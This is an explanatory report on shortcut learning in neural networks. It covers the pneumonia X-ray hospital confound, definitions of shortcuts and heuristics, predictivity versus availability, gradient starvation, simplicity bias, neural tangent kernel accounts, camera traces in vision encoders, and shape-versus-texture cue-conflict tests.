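# Shortcut learning in neural networks and how to tell which cues they ignore

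## What shortcuts, cues and heuristics are

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to rely on features that predict the right answer in their training data but stop predicting it when conditions change. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets from examples. A cue is any property of the input that could inform the network's decision, such as the texture of an object in a photograph or a distance stated in a question. A network that relies heavily on one cue often makes little use of others, including the core cue, which is the one its designers meant it to use.

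In a much-cited radiology study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and kept images from a third hospital system, in Indiana, for testing. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). The study measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together scored 0.931 on new images from those two systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the NIH and Mount Sinai images only by the pneumonia rate of the hospital they came from scored 0.861.

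Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital system an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heat maps of its activity highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. The token made the case famous, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that identified hospitals, for instance by the token, without learning much about pneumonia. *Shortcuts*, a popular article in The Gradient by three of the same authors, goes further and says the classifier used only the tokens.

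The original numbers do not support that. The token showed up in the network that identified hospitals, and even that network did not need it, because most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Within a single hospital system, where knowing the hospital does not help, the pneumonia network still scored 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Some of the Mount Sinai score may come from distinguishing inpatient wards from the emergency department, which also had different pneumonia rates, but the network had probably learned something about lungs.

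A less-discussed experiment by Zech and colleagues provides better evidence for a shortcut. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while varying how the cases were split between the two. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because they rely on only 39 pneumonia images, but the gap is far too wide to be due to chance.

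Newer X-ray models have related problems. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add one finding at a time to X-rays that had none. In every model tested, this also changed the predictions for unrelated findings. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The generator often added an enlarged heart unprompted, but an enlarged heart is no reason to predict a hernia either.

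### Why a test on similar data misses shortcuts

Training starts from examples with known answers, called labels. The procedure repeatedly feeds an image through the network, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts every parameter (the pneumonia network had almost seven million) in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Only the error guides these changes, and nothing in the procedure marks which part of the image should have produced the answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a network that sorts photographs of birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The network receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. If most waterbirds in the pictures sit on water, the network can label most of them correctly from the background.

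Developers usually test a network on examples they held back from training. Zech and colleagues, for instance, used 70% of their NIH and Mount Sinai patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test. A good score on the test set rules out a network that has merely memorised its training images. But a randomly split test set has the same regularities as the training set, because the two are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Two rules that agree on every image of that kind will get the same score, however large the test set is.

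Geirhos and colleagues illustrated this with a toy example, in which they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these data: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the objects, so it had been going by location. Most people would go by shape, but nothing in the training data favours shape over location. The network's preference for location depended on its design as well as the data, since a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image, could not have taken this shortcut.

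From this example Geirhos and colleagues build an ordering of decision rules, in which each step demands more of the rule.

| The rule relies on | Star-and-moon example | Training images | New images of the same kind | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative features | answer "star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting features | a memorised list of the training images | works | fails | fails |
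| Shortcut features | location, or the number of white pixels | works | works | fails |
| Intended features | shape | works | works | works |

A shortcut differs from the intended rule only in the last column, and the result there depends on which change the tester makes. A rule that counts white pixels still works when the objects move, but fails when their sizes vary. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats this as a case of a general problem called underspecification, in which models score alike on familiar data but behave differently on changed data. Its method trains several such models. The paper warns that even a high score on changed data guarantees little, because a model may pass by accident.

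### Competing definitions of a shortcut

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of a shortcut. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, find three in use: a feature that gives high accuracy on familiar data but fails when the data change, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt. The same features often fit all three definitions, but a feature can fit one and not another. Zech and colleagues mention chest tubes, which doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung and which often appear in X-rays labelled "collapsed lung". A network that detects the tube might do well at many hospitals but miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who still need the diagnosis.

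*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes precise the idea that a shortcut helps only during training. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part adds information about the label beyond what the core part provides in training, but not in deployment. The X-ray case fits this definition well, because knowing the hospital adds information to what the lungs show across two hospitals with very different pneumonia rates, but adds none within Indiana. The star-and-moon case does not fit, because shape alone determines the label and location adds no information, yet the network used location. A definition based on information in the data therefore leaves out cases in which the core cue was sufficient but the network used something else.

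Li and colleagues instead define a shortcut by the network's behaviour, and always relative to another feature. For example, a network might classify handwritten digits in two colours, where the digit determines the label. The first score covers pairs of images that differ in colour but share a label. It is how often the network gives both images the same answer, minus how often their labels agree. The second score is the same calculation for pairs that share a colour but differ in label. Subtracting the first score from the second and halving the result gives the shortcut bias. A network that relies only on colour scores −1 on the first and +1 on the second, a bias of 1, while one that relies only on the digit scores 0 on both. This definition makes shortcuts measurable, but it is very broad. Li and colleagues prove that any network with imperfect accuracy has some shortcut feature in their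 sense, so the word comes close to meaning "source of error".

All these definitions require deciding what the task is. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that if someone wanted to classify birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's own features would be spurious. This report follows Geirhos and colleagues in using "shortcut" to mean a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change.

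### How heuristics differ from shortcuts

The word "heuristic" comes from psychology, where *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient cognitive processes that ignore part of the information. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) write in *Homo Heuristicus* that a process can ignore whole cues, the weights of cues, or the dependencies between them. Their best-known example is a baseball outfielder running to catch a ball that is already high in the air. The player fixes their gaze on the ball and adjusts their running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. The player then reaches the landing spot without estimating the ball's distance, speed or spin, or the wind.

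A heuristic is defined by what information goes into a decision, and a shortcut by where the decision goes wrong. The location rule for stars and moons is both. The outfielder's rule is only a heuristic, because it ignores nearly everything but still works where the player needs it. The pneumonia network is harder to classify, because it seems to have combined signs in the lungs with signs of the hospital, and so relied on a shortcut without leaving out the core cue. Shortcuts by definition reduce accuracy somewhere, but Gigerenzer and Brighton report that heuristics such as take-the-best, which decides by the first reliable cue that separates the options, can predict more accurately than methods that use more information.

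### Four ways a cue can fail to affect a decision

A network that relies on one cue often neglects another. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) studies robots that act on camera images and a verbal instruction. If each instruction comes with its own irrelevant visual cue during training, a robot can end up following the cue and hardly changing its behaviour when the instruction changes. Pairing each instruction with the wrong cue exposes the problem, but doesn't show what happened to the instruction inside the network.

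To illustrate them with the stars and moons, let shape be +1 for a star and −1 for a moon. Let location be +1 in the corners where stars appeared during training, −1 in the moon corners, and 0 in the centre. The four imaginary networks below each start from a star in a star corner and answer "star".

| What happens to shape | Rule | Change shape only | Change location only | Change both | Object in the centre |
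|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | the network holds location only, and goes by its sign | star | moon | moon | shape has no effect |
| Encoded but unused | the network holds both, and goes by the sign of location | star | moon | moon | shape has no effect |
| Used but outweighed | the sign of 3 × location + shape | star | moon | moon | shape decides |
| Redundant | "star" if either cue is +1 | star | star | moon | shape decides |

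Changing the shape alone leaves all four answers as they were, for four different reasons.

No experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish a network that does not encode shape from one that encodes it but does not use it. Telling them apart requires examining the network's internal activity. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, prove that a network can encode information without using it. Their construction is essentially the table's second row, a network that encodes two independent quantities and decides by the sign of one. They count a cue as used if intervening to change its value also changes the distribution of the network's outputs. They also warn that failing to find a cue inside a network is weak evidence of its absence, since the readout method may be too crude or the sample too small.

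Real networks encode plenty of information that they don't seem to use. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) tested 945 combinations of signal feature, dataset and model, using models trained on electrical recordings of the brain. The feature was encoded and used in 68.6% of combinations, encoded but not used in 21.1%, and not encoded in 10.4%. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, found that a simple classifier could read a patient's sex from the models' internal activity with an AUC of 0.942. Removing the linear trace of sex lowered the AUC for medical findings by less than 0.001. A more flexible classifier could still recover sex afterwards, so the result concerns only linear use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) describes a similar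 gap in brains. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

An outweighed cue still affects behaviour. In the table's example, changing the shape lowers the total from 4 to 2, so the network may become less confident even though its answer stays the same, and for an object in the centre, shape determines the answer. Redundant cues are harder to detect because changing either the shape or the location alone has no effect. A researcher who tests one cue at a time could therefore conclude that neither matters, when either is sufficient. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that methods based on what would have happened without a given cause systematically miss such cases. Researchers can detect the redundancy by changing both cues together.

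As a working definition, a network ignores a cue if the cue is present and informative, yet changing it alone leaves the decision unchanged over a stated range of inputs. Which networks ignore a cue depends on that range. For objects in star corners, all four imaginary networks ignore shape. If the range also includes the moon corners, the redundant network no longer does, because a star shape there is enough to turn its answer to "star". If the centre is included too, only the two networks that make no use of shape still ignore it. The definition requires the cue to be informative because designers want a network to give the same answer wherever a cat sits in a photograph. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem case, in which networks are too invariant to changes that matter for the task.

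Whether a network can deliberately ignore a cue is contested, and the working definition does not require intention. The psychological definition doesn't either, since Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier count both conscious and unconscious processes as heuristics.

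## How training favours some cues and leaves others unused

In the star-and-moon example, shape and location predicted the label equally well, but the network used location. To explain such choices, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the correct label in the training data, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. The background of a bird photograph may be less predictive than the bird but more available, for instance because it fills more of the picture.

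### Predictivity and availability

To vary the two properties separately, Hermann and colleagues generate artificial data from two hidden numbers, one for the shortcut cue and one for the core cue. Each number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1, whose mean is above zero for examples labelled +1 and equally far below zero for examples labelled −1. The best guess of the label from one number is that number's sign, and the cue's predictivity is how often that guess is right. A mean of about 1.04 gives a predictivity of 0.85, and a mean of about 1.28 gives 0.9. Within each class, the two numbers are correlated, at 0.6 in the main experiments.

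The procedure multiplies each of the two hidden numbers by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and adds the results to make the network's input. Two settings control availability. Amplification makes a cue's part of the input larger, much as a bigger object takes up more pixels. Nesting first passes the cue through several layers of a random network, so the trained network has more computation to undo before it can use the cue. Neither setting changes how well the hidden number predicts the label.

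Suppose the shortcut has a predictivity of 0.85 and the core cue 0.9. The optimal rule is a weighted sum of the two cues, with each cue's weight proportional to its own mean minus 0.6 times the other's. The shortcut's weight is then 1.04 − 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27 and the core cue's is 1.28 − 0.6 × 1.04 = 0.66, about 2.5 times as large. This rule is right 90.7% of the time, against 90% for the core cue alone, so a network would lose only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring the shortcut. If the shortcut's predictivity fell to about 0.78, its optimal weight would be zero, even though it would still be right far more often than chance.

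To see what a trained network does, Hermann and colleagues give it 900 test inputs that cover the range of both cues evenly, including many in which the cues conflict. They then calculate:

reliance = (2/n) × ( |Σ d·sign(s)| − |Σ d·sign(c)| )

Here n is the number of inputs, d is the network's decision on each, and s and c are the hidden shortcut and core values. The paper doesn't specify whether d is coded as 0 and 1 or as −1 and +1, but only the first fits its stated range for reliance, −1 to +1. The second would give −2 to +2. A network that decides by the shortcut alone scores +1, one that decides by the core cue alone scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

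Shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the reliance of the optimal rule. In the example, the optimal rule scores about −0.67, so a network that used both cues equally would have a bias of about 0.67. The paper gives bias the same range as reliance, −1 to +1, but a network that used only the shortcut here would have a bias of about 1.67. Li and colleagues also use the name "shortcut bias", but their measure compares the network with the true labels instead of an optimal rule.

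Amplifying a cue does not change the optimal rule, because multiplying the cue by ten and dividing its weight by ten leaves every decision unchanged. But it strongly affected the trained networks. When both cues had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. Hermann and colleagues report a bias of 0.53 for one example network. In the setting above, that bias would raise reliance from −0.67 to −0.14, close to equal use of the two cues.

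The bias also depended on the network's design. It grew as the researchers added layers, in tests where the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core cue and predictivity was 0.85. Linear networks, whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs, showed relatively little bias. A single hidden layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, was enough to produce it. Nesting the core cue more deeply than the shortcut also increased the bias.

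Hermann and colleagues found similar results with images. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, on pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as one of the two cues. The network relied too much on the larger shape. When the shortcut shape was four times the size of the other, the network relied too much on it even when it was less predictive.

They then used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 while varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on pictures where bird and background agreed and fell on pictures where they conflicted, by much more than it would for an optimal classifier. A similar pattern appeared with celebrity portraits labelled "attractive" or not, where smiling was the extra cue.

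The size of this effect suggests that the background is more available than the bird, but treating it as proof would be circular, because availability is supposed to explain the extra reliance on the background. Better evidence comes from changing the pictures. Accuracy on pictures where the bird and background conflicted improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background, turned the background grey, blurred its fine detail or added noise to it. Many of these changes also affected a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, although the earlier training seemed to help.

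### How one learned cue starves the others

Availability describes which cue a network is likely to use, but not why training fails to add the other one later. Part of the reason is that the error signal shrinks as the network becomes more confident in the correct answer. Classifiers usually train by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^−m). The margin m is the network's output multiplied by the correct label (+1 or −1), so it is positive when the network is right and grows with the network's confidence. Each example changes the parameters in proportion to its residual, 1/(1 + e^m). The residual is 0.5 at the start of training, when the margin is about 0, and falls to about 0.05 at a margin of 3. The example then has only about a tenth of its initial effect on the parameters, whichever cue produced the margin.

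For example, suppose a linear rule uses two cues that always agree in training, and the shortcut's values are three times as large as the core cue's. If both weights start at zero, each update changes the shortcut's weight three times as much. That weight also multiplies a value three times as large, so the shortcut contributes nine times as much to the output. When the margin reaches 3, the shortcut supplies 2.7 and the core cue 0.3. With only the core cue, training to the same margin would have made it supply all 3. On a test input where the cues conflict, the core cue reduces the shortcut's 2.7 to 2.4, so the output still follows the shortcut.

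In *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) described a simplified case where one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some. The network soon classifies most examples correctly using the frequent feature, which slows its learning of the rarer one. They named this effect gradient starvation (the gradient is the set of adjustments computed from the network's error).

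Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) define starvation formally in *Gradient Starvation*. Each feature has a strength, which depends on the training data and the untrained network. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if making feature 1 stronger lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They prove that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength, in a very wide network trained with cross-entropy and a penalty on large weights. But their features are mathematical directions, which need not match cues that people would name, such as colour. Hermann and colleagues point out that this notion of strength also mixes predictivity with availability.

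A small change in the training data can determine whether a network uses a cue. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two curved groups of points in a plane. When the groups overlapped slightly along the horizontal axis, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points just enough for a straight line to separate the groups, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, using a different optimiser and adding several standard penalties did not make the network use the vertical coordinate again.

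Their proposed remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs instead of large weights. This keeps margins moderate, so examples keep producing an error signal. In the theory, it also removes the coupling by which learning one feature suppresses another. They tested it on coloured digits, with the task of telling 0–4 from 5–9. Colour matched the label in 90% of one half of the training images and 80% of the other half, but in only 10% of the test images. A normally trained network got 23.7% of the test images right, and one trained with spectral decoupling got 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained only on grey digits.

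The second network still used colour. On blank coloured images, both networks scored 9.4% because both followed colour, which now indicated the wrong label. Spectral decoupling had led the second network to use digit shape as well, and shape outweighed colour when both were present. The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers chose the settings with access to the test data, which real developers would not have. And because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, shape could be right only 75% of the time, so colour was the more predictive cue in training. The experiment is good evidence that a network can use a second cue alongside the first, but it doesn't show a network relying on a less predictive cue over a more predictive one.

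Starvation should also be weaker when the shortcut makes mistakes. An example that the shortcut gets wrong with a margin of −3 has a residual of 0.95, nearly twice the starting value, so a handful of exceptions can push the network strongly towards another cue. This may be why Li and colleagues got a different result with their own coloured digits, where the network learned colour quickly but digit identity became dominant later in training. However, a network can also deal with exceptions by memorising them.

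### How far simplicity bias can go

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested how completely a simple cue can displace others. Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to find simple rules, and researchers had mostly used it to explain why large networks work well on new data. Shah and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to make the best use of it. If positive examples have high values and negative examples have low ones, the boundary needs only one piece, a single cut-off. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the scale, the boundary needs four pieces.

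To find out which cues a trained network used, researchers scrambled one set of cues at a time, replacing its values with values from randomly chosen examples. This breaks the link between those cues and the label but keeps the values realistic.

| Training data | Simple cue | Complex cues | Simple cue scrambled | Complex cues scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 50 cues | one with a single cut-off, always right | 49 with five bands, always right | performance falls to guessing | no change |
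| Joined pictures | digit, 0 or 1 | vehicle, car or truck | performance falls to guessing | no change |
| Artificial, noisy | one with a single cut-off, right 95% of the time | several with seven bands, always right | performance falls to guessing | no change |

In the first case, even the networks' confidence in their answers stayed the same when Shah and colleagues scrambled all 49 complex cues. The result held with 249 complex cues and one simple cue. The networks could learn the complex cues, because when the researchers removed the simple cue, the same kinds of network used the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples.

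Each image in the second dataset combined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection with a small photograph from CIFAR-10. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four widely used image networks all classified by the digit and disregarded the vehicle, although GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone. The vehicle is therefore a clear case of an ignored cue under the working definition.

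In the third case, the shortcut lowered accuracy even on data like the training data. The networks could have been right every time by using the banded cues, but they scored only about 94–95% on new examples. They scored 98.4–99.9% on their training examples, which is more than the simple cue allows, so they had probably memorised most of the examples that cue gets wrong. Searching over learning rates and other settings did not help. Neither averaging several networks nor training them to resist small adversarial changes helped on the joined pictures or the artificial data.

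Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer. Their data contain a simple cue, which separates the classes at a single cut-off, and a complex cue with three bands, where one class sits in the middle and the other at both ends. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) summarises the mechanism: the simple cue's gradients keep growing in a constant direction, while those of the complex cue fluctuate. Examples in the two outer bands have the same label but opposite values, so their effects on a single weight largely cancel. After training, the weights for the complex cue have hardly moved from their random starting values.

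Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that a network can favour an easier cue over a more predictive one when neither is always right. A single linear layer could extract their easy cue, while their hard cue depended on whether certain input values differed. The hard cue had a predictivity of 0.9, but the network relied more on the easy cue once that cue's predictivity reached 0.8, at some loss of accuracy.

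They also found a way to predict which cue a network would favour that takes little computation. Before any training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal activity of image networks and checked how well it could read each cue. Colour was easiest to read, then shape, then texture. When two of these cues predicted the label equally well, the trained networks favoured the one that had been easier to read. The other cue sometimes became harder to read than it had been before training. In the experiment with easy and hard cues, even nonlinear classifiers could recover the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it, which suggests that otherwise the network did not encode it at all.

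Later work qualifies these results. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because features are easier to define in such data, and they offer a general definition for networks with one hidden layer. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the joined pictures and finds networks that use the vehicle, by treating the leading components of a network's spectrum as its most important features. Ordinary training rarely seems to produce such networks.

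The amount of training data may also affect which cues a network uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats a trained network as though it had found the shortest description of its training labels. That description includes the rule and the corrections to its predictions, which take more bits as the number of examples grows. If the core rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits of correction per example, the shortcut gives the shorter description up to 10,000 examples, and the core rule does after that. In tests on digits with colours and watermarks, networks changed cues in the order the theory predicted.

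On this account, more data can also do harm. If a complicated cue reveals which hospital or camera an image came from, a large enough dataset will make that cue worth learning too. The account also fits the results with the joined pictures. The digit and the vehicle are equally predictive there, so using the vehicle would not shorten the description of any example, and no amount of data would make up for the longer description of the model. The account explains the noisy case less easily, because the complex cues would have shortened the description of every example. Either the training set was still too small to reach the crossover point, or networks are not ideal compressors.

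Researchers also disagree about where the bias comes from. If gradients cause it, training without them should weaken it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* cites evidence that gradient-free optimisers also favour simple solutions, perhaps because these take up far more of the space of possible parameter settings. The choice of optimiser still seems to matter. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies an idealised form of Muon, a newer optimiser. In a two-layer linear network, ordinary gradient descent learns the strongest patterns in the data first, whereas the idealised method learns all of them at the same speed. Losing the preference for strong patterns does not necessarily help, since the paper cites work suggesting that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features.

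Networks learn simple statistics, such as class averages, before more intricate ones. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for more research on training dynamics, suggests that this may be because they favour frequent patterns, which are also simple in natural data. The experiments by Shah and colleagues are evidence against frequency being the whole explanation, because every cue in their first dataset was present in every example.

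### What the neural tangent kernel explains

The neural tangent kernel offers a way to calculate which cues come first. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. Two photographs with water in the background might have a high value, for instance, so that learning the label of one shifts the answer for the other. In an extremely wide network the kernel barely changes during training. The network's error then splits into separate patterns across the training set, called eigenvectors (or eigenfunctions, when they cover all possible inputs), and each pattern shrinks at its own rate. If the network trains on squared error, then after time t:

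error left in a pattern = error at the start × e^(−ηλt)

Here η is the learning rate and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, which is larger for patterns that the kernel reinforces more strongly. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the second still has 63% of its error left when the first has 1%.

Hermann and colleagues use the kernel to explain their results on availability. They prove that rescaling cues biases a ReLU network but not a two-layer linear network. The ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever cue has the larger product of amplification and class mean. In the worked example, it would favour the shortcut once the shortcut was amplified more than about 1.2 times as much as the core cue (1.28 / 1.04 ≈ 1.2). The proof assumes very little variation within each class and uses a simpler approximation of the ReLU kernel. It also gives only the direction of the bias,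 which may be tiny because the sensitivity measure differs between the two cues only from its ninth derivative onwards.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study another source of shortcuts, a misleading pattern shared by most training examples. In the waterbird data, for instance, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water. Lim and colleagues model such data as clusters of points and analyse a linear network. Directions towards the large clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them first.

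Lim and colleagues find that the large clusters, which the network learns first, keep their advantage even though the network could catch up on the slower patterns later in training. They keep it because the examples within each cluster are spread out. In the simplest version of the model, the cluster centres are at right angles to each other and at distance 1 from the origin. A cluster containing a share π of the examples then gets a final weight of π / (π + variance). With a within-cluster variance of 0.1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.82 and one with 5% gets 0.33. With a variance of 0.001, the weights are 1.00 and 0.98, so the advantage almost disappears.

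Cross-entropy training tends towards the rule with the largest margin on its hardest training examples, and earlier researchers had proposed this as a main cause of shortcuts. Lim and colleagues consider spectral decoupling, a penalty that holds the margins down. As the penalty grows, the decision boundary approaches the one that squared error produces, which still leans towards the large clusters. Maximising the margin therefore can't be the whole cause. It does play a part, because in their small experiments the penalty changed the boundary of networks trained with cross-entropy.

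Hermann and colleagues would not count all of this reliance as shortcut bias. They subtract the best linear rule as a baseline, and the final weights in Lim's analysis are those of the best linear fit to the data. A network can therefore rely on a shortcut because the statistics of its training data favour it, and then rely on it more because the cue is easy to extract.

Lim and colleagues also tested a ResNet-18 on the waterbird photographs and on celebrity portraits sorted by hair colour. They defined availability as how closely a way of labelling the images matches the leading patterns of the network's kernel. The shortcut labels scored higher than the true ones. They had found the shortcut labels by looking at the network's answers, so those answers were expected to match them, but this did not guarantee a high availability score. In a simpler test, they placed a patch in the corner of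 digit images, and its availability rose as they enlarged it from one pixel to 7 × 7 pixels.

The kernel account has limits. Its exact results apply to infinitely wide networks whose kernel stays fixed. Li and colleagues object that real networks change their features as they learn, and this is the process a theory of shortcuts most needs to describe. The proofs by Hermann and colleagues and by Pezeshki and colleagues cover two cues or features at a time, but a photograph contains many. Lim and colleagues allow more clusters, but only in a linear network. They also warn that a large eigenvalue doesn't always mean a large final influence. If the centre of a big cluster lies close to the origin, the network may learn its direction slowly and still give it a large weight.

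Li and colleagues try to account for changing features by modelling training as a contest between two parts of the network, one for the shortcut and one for the core cue. Their theory predicts that updates computed from the whole training set favour the shortcut, while updates from small random batches favour the core cue. In their coloured-digit experiments, smaller batches did reduce shortcut bias, and random noise in the images increased it. But the theory assumes that the two parts already exist and work independently, so it doesn't explain how they form.

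### Camera traces in large vision encoders

Networks far larger than those the theory covers also learn shortcuts, and some rely on cues that people cannot see. A vision encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use, for example to search for similar pictures. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* that these numbers depend partly on the camera that took a photograph and on how software later compressed it. An encoder can therefore give two unrelated pictures more similar numbers because the same type of camera took them.

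Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, traced encoders' sensitivity to camera and compression settings to the training data. Photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and JPEG compression also differs between categories of image. In ImageNet, compression settings are only weakly associated with category. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association is 0.047 in the version with about 1,000 categories and 0.067 in the version with about 21,000. Encoders trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression settings, but the two versions differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that the stronger association caused the greater sensitivity.

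More convincing evidence comes from a controlled experiment. Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training images with 22 combinations of JPEG settings, assigning one combination to each category. They varied how often images received their category's combination and trained a ResNet-50 on each version. They then classified test images by finding the most similar training images. In one condition, the training images from the correct category shared the test image's compression settings, and in the other, those from the wrong categories did. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions was larger when more of the images used to train the network had received their category's combination.

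When category and compression were most strongly linked in training, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same link. The networks also became better at detecting resizing and camera make, which the researchers had not linked to the categories, so they seem to have learned to use faint pixel-level traces in general. Training on captioned photographs from the web had a similar effect. Camera settings interfered more with recognition when the researchers chose training photographs whose topics were more closely tied to those settings.

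These experiments varied how predictive the traces were, but not how easy they were to extract. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that networks pick up the traces because they are simpler than the contents of a picture. That would fit the work on simplicity bias, but they did not test it separately. The explanation is plausible, because a classifier could identify the traces well from the first two of the ResNet-50's five blocks of layers. The traces became harder to identify in the deepest blocks of a network trained on the original images, but easier to identify throughout the network when compression was strongly linked to category.

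Camera traces had only a mild influence on a ResNet-50 trained on the original images, but encoders trained to match pictures with captions were among the most sensitive to them. Reducing even a mild influence may be worthwhile. When Stojnić and colleagues randomly changed colours, blurred images and turned some of them grey during training, a ResNet-50 became much less sensitive to the traces, and its accuracy on a test set of sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. Those changes also disrupt colour and fine texture, so the reduced sensitivity to camera traces may explain only part of the improvement.

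## Changing the input to see which cues matter

Stojnić and colleagues learned what their encoders relied on by changing a photograph's compression and checking whether the answer changed. Most behavioural tests of cue use work the same way. They need no access to a network's internal activity, so researchers can run them on commercial models and often on people. Some tests set two cues against each other, some remove part of the input, and some change a single fact that ought to reverse the answer. With a language model, researchers can also ask which cues it used. These tests can give different results for the same network, because the cue it follows when two conflict may not be the one it needs most.

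### Cue conflict between shape and texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether image networks go mostly by texture or, as many researchers had assumed, combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The study used style transfer, which repaints one photograph with the surface patterns of another. When shown an image with the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant, a ResNet-50 labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

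The researchers made 1,280 such images from 160 photographs of objects and 48 textures, covering 16 categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They used only objects and textures that all four of their networks recognised on their own. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture. For both people and networks, the study calculated:

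shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9% and the ResNet-50 scored 22.1%. The other networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet).

Geirhos and colleagues then repainted every ImageNet training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The network's design therefore did not force it to use texture, but training on ordinary photographs did little to discourage it, because texture predicts the label in those images.

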